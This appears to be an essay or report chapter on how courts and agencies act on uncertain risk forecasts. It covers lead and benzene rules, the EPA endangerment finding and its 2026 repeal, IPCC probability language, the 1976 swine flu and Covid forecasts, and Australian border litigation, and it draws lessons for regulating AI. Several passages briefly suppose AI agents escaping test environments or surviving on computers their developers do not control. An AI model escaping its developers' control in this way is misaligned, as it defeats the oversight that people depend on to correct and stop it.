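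Proof was hard to get because, although cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, people also swallowed lead in food and flakes of old paint, and lead in the blood looks the same wherever it came from. A divided three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations, set the limits aside. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the limits by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

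Judge Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unharmed. He read danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can count as much as a large chance of a lesser one. He relied on an earlier case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, where nearby towns got their drinking water. Doctors had only an unproven theory that swallowing the fibres caused cancer. The court still found a danger, but it gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote.

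Wright also rejected the argument that lead from exhausts had to be dangerous by itself, since it added to lead from other sources. He limited the trade-off between probability and severity, citing in a footnote a case in which the court had let nuclear officials pay little attention to the worst reactor accidents because they were so improbable.

The EPA turned out to be right about the claim the companies disputed most, that lead from exhaust ended up in people's blood. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded gasoline. Congress had already endorsed Wright's approach in 1977, when it changed the key phrase to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

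### Ethyl and Benzene

The 1980 Benzene decision, which threw out OSHA's workplace limit under a different statute, looks stricter. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980) describes the evidence of harm at the old limit as "sketchy at best". The justices left the agency to choose a level of risk between two markers, one in a thousand and one in a billion, which are a factor of a million apart.

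The two decisions are mostly compatible. Ethyl lets a lower risk count as significant when the harm is worse, and Benzene requires the agency to show that the risk is probably significant. They conflict when nobody can calculate the risk. Wright thought an agency could then act on reasonable concern and a policy judgment. Justice Marshall, dissenting for four justices in Benzene, warned that the ruling would make workers bear the risk whenever scientists could not yet quantify it.

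In 1987 OSHA estimated that a working lifetime of exposure to benzene at ten parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, compared with ten at one part per million, and it reinstated the limit the Court had struck down. The original limit was sound, but the better analysis took seven years. Nicholson and Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposure above one part per million since 1978 would eventually kill between 30 and 490 people.

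A law that required such a calculation from an AI regulator might block action for much longer than seven years, because the regulator would have no exposed workers to count. Lawmakers who want an agency to act on such forecasts would do better to copy the Clean Air Act's wording.

### From Massachusetts to the 2009 finding

In 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, partly because it thought the science was too uncertain. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA could still decline to regulate if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it had a good reason under the statute for not deciding whether they did. Uncertainty would justify not deciding only if it was "so profound" that it prevented a reasoned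 judgment.

An AI agency under a similar law could not refuse to act just because experts disagree about whether the chance of extinction is 3% or 0.38%. It would have to explain why it could not reach a reasoned judgment, even about smaller dangers. It might be able to explain that about extinction, but would find it much harder to do so about AI agents that break out of test environments.

The EPA answered the Court with the endangerment finding, which Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* dates to 15 December 2009 in the official record. The agency found that six greenhouse gases endangered health and welfare and that new motor vehicles contributed to the problem. It drew mainly on reviews by other organizations, above all the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research.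 The case that people were causing the warming had three parts.

The first was physics. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise lose to space. If its concentration rises from *C*₀ to *C*, the extra heating in watts per square metre is about 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀), so a doubling adds 3.7 watts. That alone would warm the surface by a little over 1°C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and other feedbacks increase or reduce the warming. In 2007 the IPCC estimated that a doubling would probably cause between 2 and 4.5°C of warming in the long run.

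The second part was observation. Thermometers had recorded the warming, and tree rings, ice cores and other traces suggested that it was unusual. The third was computer models, which reproduced the warming of recent decades only when researchers included human emissions as well as natural influences such as volcanoes and changes in the Sun.

Industry groups and several states challenged the finding, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). The challengers wanted the EPA to say what level of risk counted as endangerment, but the judges, citing *Ethyl*, held that the agency did not need a numerical threshold. They also rejected the complaint that the EPA had handed its judgment to the IPCC. They wrote that an agency may use other people's reviews as evidence and need not "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time.

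### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC's authors use fixed phrases for probability:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it "very likely" that the rise in greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century.

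The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's likelihood, on a scale from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. The 2007 report also attached odds to these levels, so that "high confidence" meant about eight chances in ten of being right. Readers could easily mix up the two scales, and new guidance in 2010 took the numbers out of the confidence scale. The IPCC's 2021 report shows why both scales are useful. It found that the Atlantic current that helps to warm Europe would very likely weaken this century, but expressed only medium confidence that the current would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

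AI forecasters could easily adopt the confidence scale. A judge would learn more from a witness who gave a 3% chance of extinction with low confidence than from one who gave only the 3%. The likelihood phrases would be less helpful, because 3% and 0.38% both count as "very unlikely" despite differing eightfold. Most people also find that phrase reassuring, which makes it a poor description of a 3% chance of extinction. Even the IPCC's readers misjudge the phrases. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people took "very likely" to mean well below 90%.

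### How the projections turned out

Climate scientists have published projections for long enough that others can check them. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed through 2017. Ten matched the measurements within the margin of error.

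A projection can be wrong because the model has the physics wrong or because the modellers misjudged how much people would emit. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of extra heating. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade because its modellers expected the heating to grow by 0.6 watts per square metre, but the heating grew by 0.4 watts and the planet warmed by 0.2°C. The projection was 50% too high, but the ratio was 0.5 in both cases, so the model had the physics right. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. The best-known miss, the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, projected about 50% too much warming, largely because they expected more methane and refrigerant gases than people released.

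The result is limited to global average temperature, which is one of the easier things to project with a climate model. Projections of local rainfall are less accurate. The EPA had to predict harm to health and welfare, not just warming, and that harm depends on how people adapt. A good record on gradual warming also doesn't show that anyone can predict when an ocean current will collapse.

AI forecasts have no comparable record. The tournament's resolved questions about AI mostly tested predictions of how fast the technology would improve, which is closer to checking climate modellers' guesses about emissions than their physics. Nobody has the equivalent of the physics, which would be a rule for how much harm follows from a given level of AI ability. The expert panel at least separated the pace of progress from the resulting harm by giving separate odds of harm for slow and rapid progress.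 If AI progresses rapidly, analysts will know which odds to use, but not whether those odds were right.

### The repeal

On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding and repealed every federal limit on greenhouse gases from motor vehicles. Its July 2025 proposal had argued, as an alternative ground, that the forecasts had failed, suggesting that data since 2009 had shown many of them to be too pessimistic. In the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency kept its "concerns" about the science but did not rely on them.

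EPA relies first on legal grounds. It now reads "air pollution" as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which would exclude gases that do harm by warming the whole planet. It also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) stresses that the Supreme Court never reviewed the 2009 finding itself.

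The third ground is futility. The EPA calculated that if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the world would be about 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than otherwise, and sea level 1.4 centimetres lower. It considered both effects too small to matter because they fall within the normal variation in the measurements. For example, the global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

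The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* calls this contradictory, because the agency uses climate models while claiming not to rely on climate science. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) similarly finds that one of the supposedly legal grounds rests on a scientific conclusion. The agency can partly defend itself by saying that it assumed the models were valid for the sake of argument, and that lawyers can argue a rule would achieve little even if the other side's science is right.

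The comparison with natural variation is weaker. A permanent shift of 0.037°C raises temperatures in hot and cold years alike, and its size relative to natural variation does not indicate how many people it harms. In 2009 the EPA put the vehicles' share of global emissions at 4.3% and reasoned that every contributor must do its part, since otherwise each could excuse itself by pointing to the others. Wright's reasoning about lead from several sources supports the 2009 view.

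A company could also argue that an AI rule is futile, and that argument might be stronger than it is against a climate rule. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids emitting reduces warming slightly, whatever other countries do. But if one country stops its developers from building a dangerous system and a foreign rival builds it a year later, the full harm may still occur. The agency would have to show that the delay was valuable in itself or that other countries would adopt similar rules.

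### The Energy Department's report and the lawsuits

The proposal's scientific case relied on a report that the US Department of Energy had commissioned from five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change. More than 85 climate scientists published a rebuttal accusing the five of using evidence selectively. A September 2025 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. The EPA noted the criticism of the department's report and did not rely on the report for any part of the final rule. It said the Academies' review was irrelevant because the question was now a legal one.

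Dropping the scientific argument was probably a good tactic. Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, *FCC v. Fox*, an agency whose new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings must justify the change in more detail. To keep that argument, the EPA would have had to explain, study by study, why it no longer accepted evidence that had survived a court challenge and grown since.

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, and states, cities and others followed (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). In April, some of the groups and 24 state attorneys general also asked the EPA to reconsider, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported a further suit in June over the agency's procedures.

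Much of the dispute so far has been about the futility calculation, which the public never had a chance to criticise. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes a July motion from about 20 states and many cities and campaign groups. They complained that the EPA had first relied on the Energy Department's group, which a federal court had found to have broken transparency laws, and had then substituted a new analysis with undisclosed methods and data. The complaint matters if the calculation is one of the grounds for the repeal, because outsiders often find the mistakes in a forecast, though Menton, a blogger hostile to the challengers, thinks it trivial.

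On 5 October 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the repeal or pause the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The judges who will decide the merits will also rule on a request to add material to the record.

### What Loper Bright changes

Under *Chevron* (1984), federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer to agencies on questions of fact and scientific prediction, as they did in the nuclear waste case, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion.

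The Clean Air Act seems to leave the assessment of danger to the EPA administrator, because it requires the administrator to regulate pollutants that "in his judgment" contribute to dangerous air pollution. A court would decide whether "air pollution" can include a gas that warms the whole planet. If it can, the administrator would decide how dangerous the gas is, and the court would review the administrator's reasoning.

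Loper Bright weakens Ethyl in one respect, because the judges in Ethyl said they owed great deference to the EPA's reading of "endanger". But Wright also wrote that the reading was correct, and Congress then changed the statute to match. Loper Bright doesn't help the EPA's repeal either, since judges owe no deference to the agency's new reading of "air pollution". The Supreme Court's membership is a larger threat to the 2009 finding than Loper Bright. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* observes that none of the five justices in the Massachusetts majority is still on the Court, while three of the four dissenters are.

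An agency that tried to halt advanced AI under an old consumer protection law would face both doctrines. Even with good evidence for the forecast, it would have to convince a judge that the law covers the risk of catastrophe and that Congress clearly gave it authority over a decision of that size.

### Teaching judges the science

The judges who upheld the lead limits disagreed about how much science a judge needs to know. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought it was "dangerously unreliable" for judges without technical training to review technical evidence, and wanted courts to make sure that agencies followed an open procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough to tell whether an agency's reasoning made sense. According to *Precautionary Controls*, a commentary on the case, Wright had to play down how unusual the EPA's predictions were to fit them into ordinary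 judicial review.

Federal judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' education agency, publishes with the National Academies. The fourth edition appeared at the end of 2025 with a new chapter on climate science. A group of Republican state attorneys general objected that the chapter took sides on issues in pending lawsuits and that its authors had ties to people who support such suits. In February 2026 the Center removed the chapter from its version, but the National Academies kept it in theirs.

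The complaint about the authors deserved an answer, for the same reason that objections to CERN choosing its own physicists to review the collider did. An independent review of the chapter would have been a better answer. Judges still have to decide climate cases, and without a neutral guide they depend more on experts paid by the parties. A guide to forecasts of AI catastrophe would be harder to write because experts agree less, and the companies and campaigners on either side would have just as much reason to attack it.

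### Courts that turned projections into duties

Courts elsewhere have gone further and held that climate projections oblige governments to act. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Urgenda. The judges derived the duty from the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. They held that a risk can be "immediate" in law even if the harm is decades away. The 25% figure was the low end of a range for rich countries in the IPCC's 2007 report. The state argued that Dutch emissions were a tiny share of the world's, much as the EPA would later argue about American cars. The judges replied that each country must do its part.

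In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the rights of an association of older women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. The association had to show only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing harm, not that Swiss action would have prevented any particular harm. The court let Switzerland decide how much to cut emissions, provided that it set a timetable and a limit on total emissions.

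The International Court of Justice reached the broadest conclusion. In a unanimous but non-binding advisory opinion of July 2025, it said that every state must use its best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate, and it treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science. Before the hearings, its judges met IPCC scientists to better understand the findings, which is roughly what Leventhal wanted judges to do.

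None of these courts had to choose between rival forecasts. The Dutch government accepted the IPCC's conclusions, and governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they can hardly dispute those summaries later in court. But in November 2024, a Dutch appeals court held that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions and still overturned an order to cut them by 45%, because the science did not establish how much any one oil company should cut.

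A claimant who asked a court to impose similar duties over AI would have trouble at both stages. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they gave no probability and agreed on no limit. Governments do not approve the *International AI Safety Report* line by line, and the report leaves the main questions about loss of control open. A court could perhaps find a general duty to study the risk and prepare for it. To order a particular company to stop at a particular level of AI ability, however, it would need something like the figure that the Shell judges looked for and didn't find.

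## Pandemic projections, from swine flu to Covid-19

Climate scientists have had decades to compare their projections with measured temperatures, but health officials who find a new virus may have to act within weeks, before anyone knows whether it will spread.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

Early in 1976, a flu virus that normally infects pigs turned up at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One soldier died and thirteen fell ill. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that up to 500 recruits may have caught the virus, while *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the number at more than 200. The virus resembled the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 450,000 Americans. Few people under 50 were likely to be immune. But by March, nobody had found it spreading between people outside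 the camp.

David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), consulted a panel of experts on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they had not discussed these numbers at the meeting. Sencer's memo to his superiors called a pandemic a "strong possibility", a phrase few readers would take to mean a chance as low as 2%. Within two weeks President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country by December.

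The injections began on 1 October, but the pandemic did not occur. Officials suspended the injections on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. By then about 45 million people had received the vaccine, according to Sencer in *Swine-Origin Influenza*. Epidemiologists later estimated that it caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 recipients, or about 450 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put the death rate at one in two million recipients, which implies about 22 deaths.

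The false alarm does not show that the forecast was wrong, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. The plan was also defensible given the odds, even if officials had known that vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 100 deaths. The 1918 flu killed more than 400 of every 100,000 Americans, so a pandemic only a hundredth as deadly would have killed about 8,000 of those 200 million. If the vaccine prevented all these deaths, the action threshold was 100/8,000, or 1.25%, which is below the bottom of the experts' range.

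That calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. Officials could also have made the vaccine, stored it, and used it only if the virus reappeared. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the panel, asked what evidence would make them switch from mass vaccination to a stockpile, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already dismissed the idea because a shot takes two weeks to work, and air travellers could spread flu faster than that. One official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

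Sceptics in the state health departments told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak. This claim was easier to make in hindsight, and two months might have been too slow. But a delay in March would have done little harm, because only the order for the eggs in which manufacturers grow the vaccine was urgent.

In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated the decision to manufacture the vaccine from the decision to inject it. He could have tied the second decision to a trigger everyone understood, such as another outbreak of a given size. They also wanted officials to publish their assumptions and set dates for checking them. Two of the plan's assumptions caused delays: that one dose per person would be enough, and that Congress would not need to pass a law on who would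 pay for injuries.

Sencer and his immediate superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused to put a number on the danger. They thought numbers would mislead laypeople. They probably did not intend it, but their refusal meant that in July, after months without another case, Ford's advisers could still tell him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. If they had said 10% in March, he could have asked in July whether it was still 10%. Neustadt and Fineberg also value numbers because two experts who give different ones have to explain why. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest Alexander's question as the next best thing if experts won't give numbers: what evidence would make us change course, and to what?

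An AI regulator could use both lessons. It might order developers to build and rehearse a way to shut down every copy of a model, and it might state beforehand what would lead it to order a shutdown, such as an AI agent surviving for a week on computers its developer does not control. The regulator would then have less reason to exaggerate the danger to get the preparations approved. Even when nobody is hurt, exaggeration can make people distrust later requests. Neustadt and Fineberg expected that the next time the CDC asked for something new in preventive medicine, people would accuse it of crying wolf.

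### Half a million deaths, on one condition

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published the most famous forecast of the Covid-19 pandemic, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. The team used census data to build a simulated Britain whose inhabitants had households, schools and workplaces. About a third of simulated infections happened at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

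Two inputs mattered most. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. They based this number, called R₀, on the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan. They also assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a plausible range from 0.4% to 1.4%.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. If people mix at random, the share *z* of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−R₀*z*). For an R₀ of 2.4, *z* is 88%, compared with 81% in the simulation, partly because real people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues. If 81% of Britain's roughly 65 million inhabitants caught the disease and 0.9% of those infected died, there would be about 470,000 deaths, compared with 510,000 in the simulation.

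Ferguson and colleagues projected this figure for a scenario they called unlikely, in which the government did nothing and people did not change their behaviour on their own. They also forecast the effects of various policies. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding the old would halve the deaths but still leave hospitals needing eight times as many intensive care beds as they could provide. The team therefore recommended much stricter measures.

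The forecast death tolls under those measures were far lower. One set of results in an online edition of the same report, Imperial College London's *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, assumes an R₀ of 2.6 and projects 550,000 deaths over two years with no response. With the full set of restrictions, it projects 12,000 deaths if the government tightens them whenever intensive care units admit 60 Covid patients in a week, and 48,000 if it waits for 400.

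### Why the outcome cannot settle the argument

Britain went into lockdown a week after Report 9 appeared. By the end of 2023, the UK had recorded more than 230,000 Covid deaths, less than half the report's best-known figure. Some critics concluded that the forecast had failed.

Report 9 contained a conditional forecast that about 510,000 people would die if nobody responded. People did respond, so the number of deaths neither confirmed nor refuted the forecast. For the same reason, the difference between 510,000 and the real toll does not measure how many lives lockdown saved. A conditional forecast differs from what social scientists call a self-defeating prophecy. If a minister had simply announced that 510,000 people would die, the announcement might have frightened the public into staying at home and so made itself false.

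Researchers can still check the inputs. In the summer of 2020 another Imperial team tested about 100,000 people in England for antibodies and estimated that 0.9% of those infected had died, the rate Report 9 had assumed. The assumed R₀ was probably too low, because it implied that infections doubled about every five days, when in March they were doubling every three or four. Ministers therefore had less time than the report suggested.

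A conditional forecast can also be checked against the outcome if somebody meets the condition, or nearly does. Sweden kept its shops, restaurants and most schools open. In April 2020 a group of researchers adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden and forecast about 96,000 deaths by July under the policy then in force. About 5,500 people died. Swedes had voluntarily cut their contacts by more than the model allowed for. The Swedish result is stronger evidence of the weakness of such models than anything that happened in Britain.

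The two cases also differ in how much observers can learn when a predicted disaster does not happen. In 1976 swine flu failed to spread even in countries that vaccinated nobody against it, so the vaccine cannot explain its absence. In 2020 nearly every country responded in some way, which left few countries for a similar comparison. AI regulation could easily face the same problem as the 2020 response. If every leading developer adopts strict safeguards and no catastrophe follows, the companies will call the forecast a false alarm and the regulator will credit the safeguards.

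A regulator can prepare for that argument by asking the forecaster for two estimates, one with the proposed rule in effect and one without it. If the rule takes effect, only the first can be scored, but a forecaster who gets it badly wrong loses some credibility on the second. For the early steps of a forecast, researchers can compare both cases directly by running the same AI model with and without a safeguard in a closed test, which nobody could do for pandemic measures in Britain.

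### Other criticisms of Report 9

Software engineers criticized the Imperial code, which was old and poorly documented. The team released a cleaned-up version, and an independent check confirmed that it reproduces the report's main tables, according to Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon in *CovidSim Report 9*. This answers the suspicion that the numbers came from a programming error, but it does not show that the model represents Britain accurately.

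A more serious problem is that the results depend strongly on inputs that nobody knew well. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues counted 940 inputs in the model, varied about 60 that seemed important and found that 19 of those accounted for most of the variation in its results. The model amplified the uncertainty in those inputs by up to 300%. Report 9 did show results for several values of R₀, but a reader who saw only "510,000" would not have known how widely they varied. A second model gave some support. According to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand*, it projected 350,000 deaths in the UK by December 2021 without restrictions. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams relied on much the same early data.

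Other critics objected that Report 9 left out the harm that restrictions would do to schooling, businesses and mental health. Ferguson and colleagues had said explicitly that they were not considering the economic or ethical side. This is a fair defence of the modellers, but it doesn't excuse the government for deciding without a comparable forecast of those harms. A regulator would face the same problem if it received a detailed estimate of the deaths from AI and only vague remarks about the harm of restricting it, or the reverse.

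### Palmer v. Western Australia

In Australia, epidemiologists had to defend their forecasts under cross-examination. Western Australia closed its border to the rest of the country on 5 April 2020, with some exemptions. Clive Palmer, a Queensland mining magnate, applied to enter and officials refused. He sued under section 92 of the constitution, which requires trade and movement between the states to be "absolutely free". The courts have never read those words literally, so the state could win by showing it had a good enough reason for the closure.

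Australia's highest court, the High Court, sent the factual dispute to a federal trial judge, Darryl Rangiah. In *Palmer v State of Western Australia (No 4)* (2020), he had to determine how likely infected travellers were to bring the virus in if the border reopened. Five medical experts first met without the lawyers and listed what they agreed and disagreed about. They then testified together, so a lawyer questioning one could ask the others to reply. This procedure narrowed the dispute considerably. All five agreed, for instance, that uncontrolled outbreaks had started from a single infected person in places with good testing.

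Tony Blakely, an epidemiologist, offered the most careful numbers, beginning with an estimate of how many carriers a state fails to detect. If 20 people a day catch the virus, and 7 of them (35%) never have symptoms but stay infectious for 16 days, there are 7 × 16 = 112 asymptomatic carriers at any time. The other 13 take a week to get a diagnosis, which adds 13 × 7 = 91. The total is about 200 undetected carriers, or ten for every new daily case.

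Using figures up to 4 July, Blakely estimated a 0.4% chance each month that a hidden carrier would arrive from New South Wales. Less than three weeks later, the same method gave 4%. He thought the true figure might be four times higher or lower. His model also left out people who travel knowing they are ill, and Rangiah thought it naive to ignore them. Two people had just flown to Queensland with symptoms after lying about having been in Victoria, where the outbreak was worst.

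Rangiah concluded that nobody could accurately quantify the probability, so he described the risk as high from Victoria, moderate from New South Wales, low from three other places and very low from Tasmania. He rated the risk from Queensland "uncertain" because the virus had only just returned there. Since an uncontrolled outbreak could be catastrophic, he found that officials should take a precautionary approach.

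Rangiah kept a limited role for Blakely's model. He treated a high estimate as a useful reason to keep the border closed but a low one as a weak reason to open it, because the inputs were shaky and the situation was changing fast. This makes sense if an outbreak would do much more damage than an unnecessary closure. But Rangiah considered only health, since the parties had asked him to leave economic and social harm aside. His approach also meant modelling could help the state much more than it could help Palmer.

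The verbal ratings were too vague to check later. Rangiah called the risk of infected arrivals from New South Wales "moderate" without saying what range of probabilities the word covered. Blakely, by contrast, estimated a 3.6% chance a month that travellers from there would start an outbreak, or about 20% over six months (1 − 0.964^6). Rangiah could have given a wide range for each state and still explained why he distrusted it.

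Rangiah's handling of the witnesses is a better model for AI cases. He relied most on Kamalini Lokuge, who had fought Ebola outbreaks. She tied her claims to data and admitted where she lacked data. He gave less weight to a distinguished microbiologist who kept relying on phrases like "in my view". He gave no weight to the calculations of a third expert, who had assumed that 95% of people with flu-like symptoms would get tested, although he accepted elsewhere that at most half would. That expert had also attached the wrong appendix to his report.

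In *Telstra v. Hornsby*, an Australian judge had applied the precautionary principle as a legal rule. Rangiah instead accepted it as a fact about good practice, because the experts testified that people who control epidemics follow it. AI developers have no comparable settled practice that a witness could describe.

Palmer lost 5–0 in the High Court in November 2020, though the judges disagreed about how to test whether a restriction is proportionate, as AUSPUBLAW's *Palmer v Western Australia* (2021) notes. Bar News' *Constitutional Algebra* credits Rangiah's findings with helping them reach the same result, and notes that two of the judges mentioned precaution with apparent approval. The article overstates those findings when it says Rangiah found the closure reasonably necessary, because he had deliberately left that question to the High Court.

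In *Palmer v Western Australia* (2021), the High Court of Australia held that the constitutional question was whether the emergency law was valid, not whether each order made under it was. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the risk from Queensland had fallen since August, as Palmer claimed. This matters because the closure was hardest to justify for the safest states. Rangiah had rejected Western Australia's claim that it could not safely relax the border for anyone while the virus was spreading anywhere in Australia. *Palmer* is good authority that a legislature may let officials act on a danger nobody can quantify, but much weaker authority that a particular restriction was right or should have lasted as long as it did.

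### How long a court should defer

In May 2020 California limited religious services to a quarter of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), a church asked the U.S. Supreme Court to suspend the limit and lost by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials need especially broad latitude in "areas fraught with medical and scientific uncertainties". He compared services to concerts and lectures, where crowds also sit together for a long time and which California restricted at least as severely. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, compared services to supermarkets, offices and restaurants, which had no such cap.

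Six months later the Supreme Court ruled the other way, again by five to four. New York had limited religious services to 10 people in the areas with the most infections and 25 in the next worst, and on 25 November the Court blocked these limits. *Supreme Court Enjoins, Pending Appeal, New York's COVID-19 Capacity Limits* (2020) reports that the majority held the rules were not neutral because they singled out houses of worship. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the reasoning in *South Bay* "has expired according to its own terms", a line that NCLA, a civil liberties group, soon quoted in a filing in another case. By November officials had had the time they needed in May, when they knew little about the virus.

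Better evidence does not explain the whole change. *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (Vile, 2020) points out that the four dissenters in May already opposed the limits. They won in November because Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg. New York's limits were also much tighter than California's. *Justices lift New York’s COVID-related attendance limits on worship services* (Howe, 2020) reports that Justice Sotomayor thought the November case was easier for the state than the May one, because New York treated worship better than comparable secular gatherings.

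Roberts's votes are better evidence that judges defer less as time passes. He dissented in November, mainly because New York had already lifted the limits on the groups that sued. But in February 2021, after California had had nearly a year to learn how the virus spread, he voted to block its complete ban on indoor worship services in the worst-hit areas, while leaving a 25% capacity limit in place. He still thought courts owed public health officials broad deference, but he could not accept that the safe number of worshippers in even the largest cathedral was zero.

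This seems the right way to treat an early forecast. When officials know little, a judge who insists on proof will usually block them until it is too late. After a year, a continued lack of proof may mean that they have not looked. How quickly deference should fade depends on how quickly anyone could have learned more. Covid produced new data every week. An agency that restricts AI agents because they might escape their developers' control can collect incident reports and test results within months, and a court should expect to see them when the agency renews the rule. The probability of extinction by 2100 will not become clear so quickly, and a judge could not fairly hold that against the agency. If new evidence supports the forecast, the restriction no longer depends on deference.

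### Planning for the wrong disaster

British officials had been forecasting a pandemic for years before Covid. For each danger on the national list, they wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they thought plausible enough to plan for. In the public list of 2017, they wrote that pandemic flu might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but that an outbreak of another new disease might kill up to 100.

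The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, criticised this method in its first report in July 2024. It found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had concentrated on a single flu scenario and mostly planned to cope with deaths instead of preventing them. They had given little thought to mass testing or lockdowns. The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

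The flu scenario's death toll was about right, but it still led to a poor plan because the preparations officials needed depended on how the disease spread and whether they could stop it. Relying on the forecast of a month-long grid failure caused by AI could lead to the same mistake. A utility that prepared only for that failure might buy a month's supply of fuel but neglect the ability to cut off an AI system's access within minutes, which would be more useful in a smaller, more likely incident.

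The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025 on the decisions made during the pandemic, called the response "too little, too late". It found that the scientific advisers had done good work at great speed, but that ministers had never told them clearly what the government was trying to achieve. Modellers who can estimate the deaths under each policy still cannot choose between policies for a minister who has not said how many deaths, or how much disruption, would be acceptable.

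The Inquiry also relied on a model. It reported that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020, or 48% of the total. This is a conditional forecast about the past, which nobody can check against an outcome. The estimate also depends on how much of the fall in infections one attributes to the legal order rather than to the many people who had begun to stay at home before it. The 23,000 figure deserves the same caution as the 510,000, although an earlier lockdown would very probably have saved many lives.

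One influence on the delay was some officials' fear that if restrictions began too soon, the public would tire of them and stop complying when it mattered most. The Inquiry found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science. Outsiders spent months looking for errors in Imperial's code, but the forecast about fatigue had no model, code or data to inspect. An AI company is also making a forecast when it tells a regulator to wait because strict rules would drive developers abroad, and the regulator should ask for the evidence.

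## AI laws and codes that rest on forecasts

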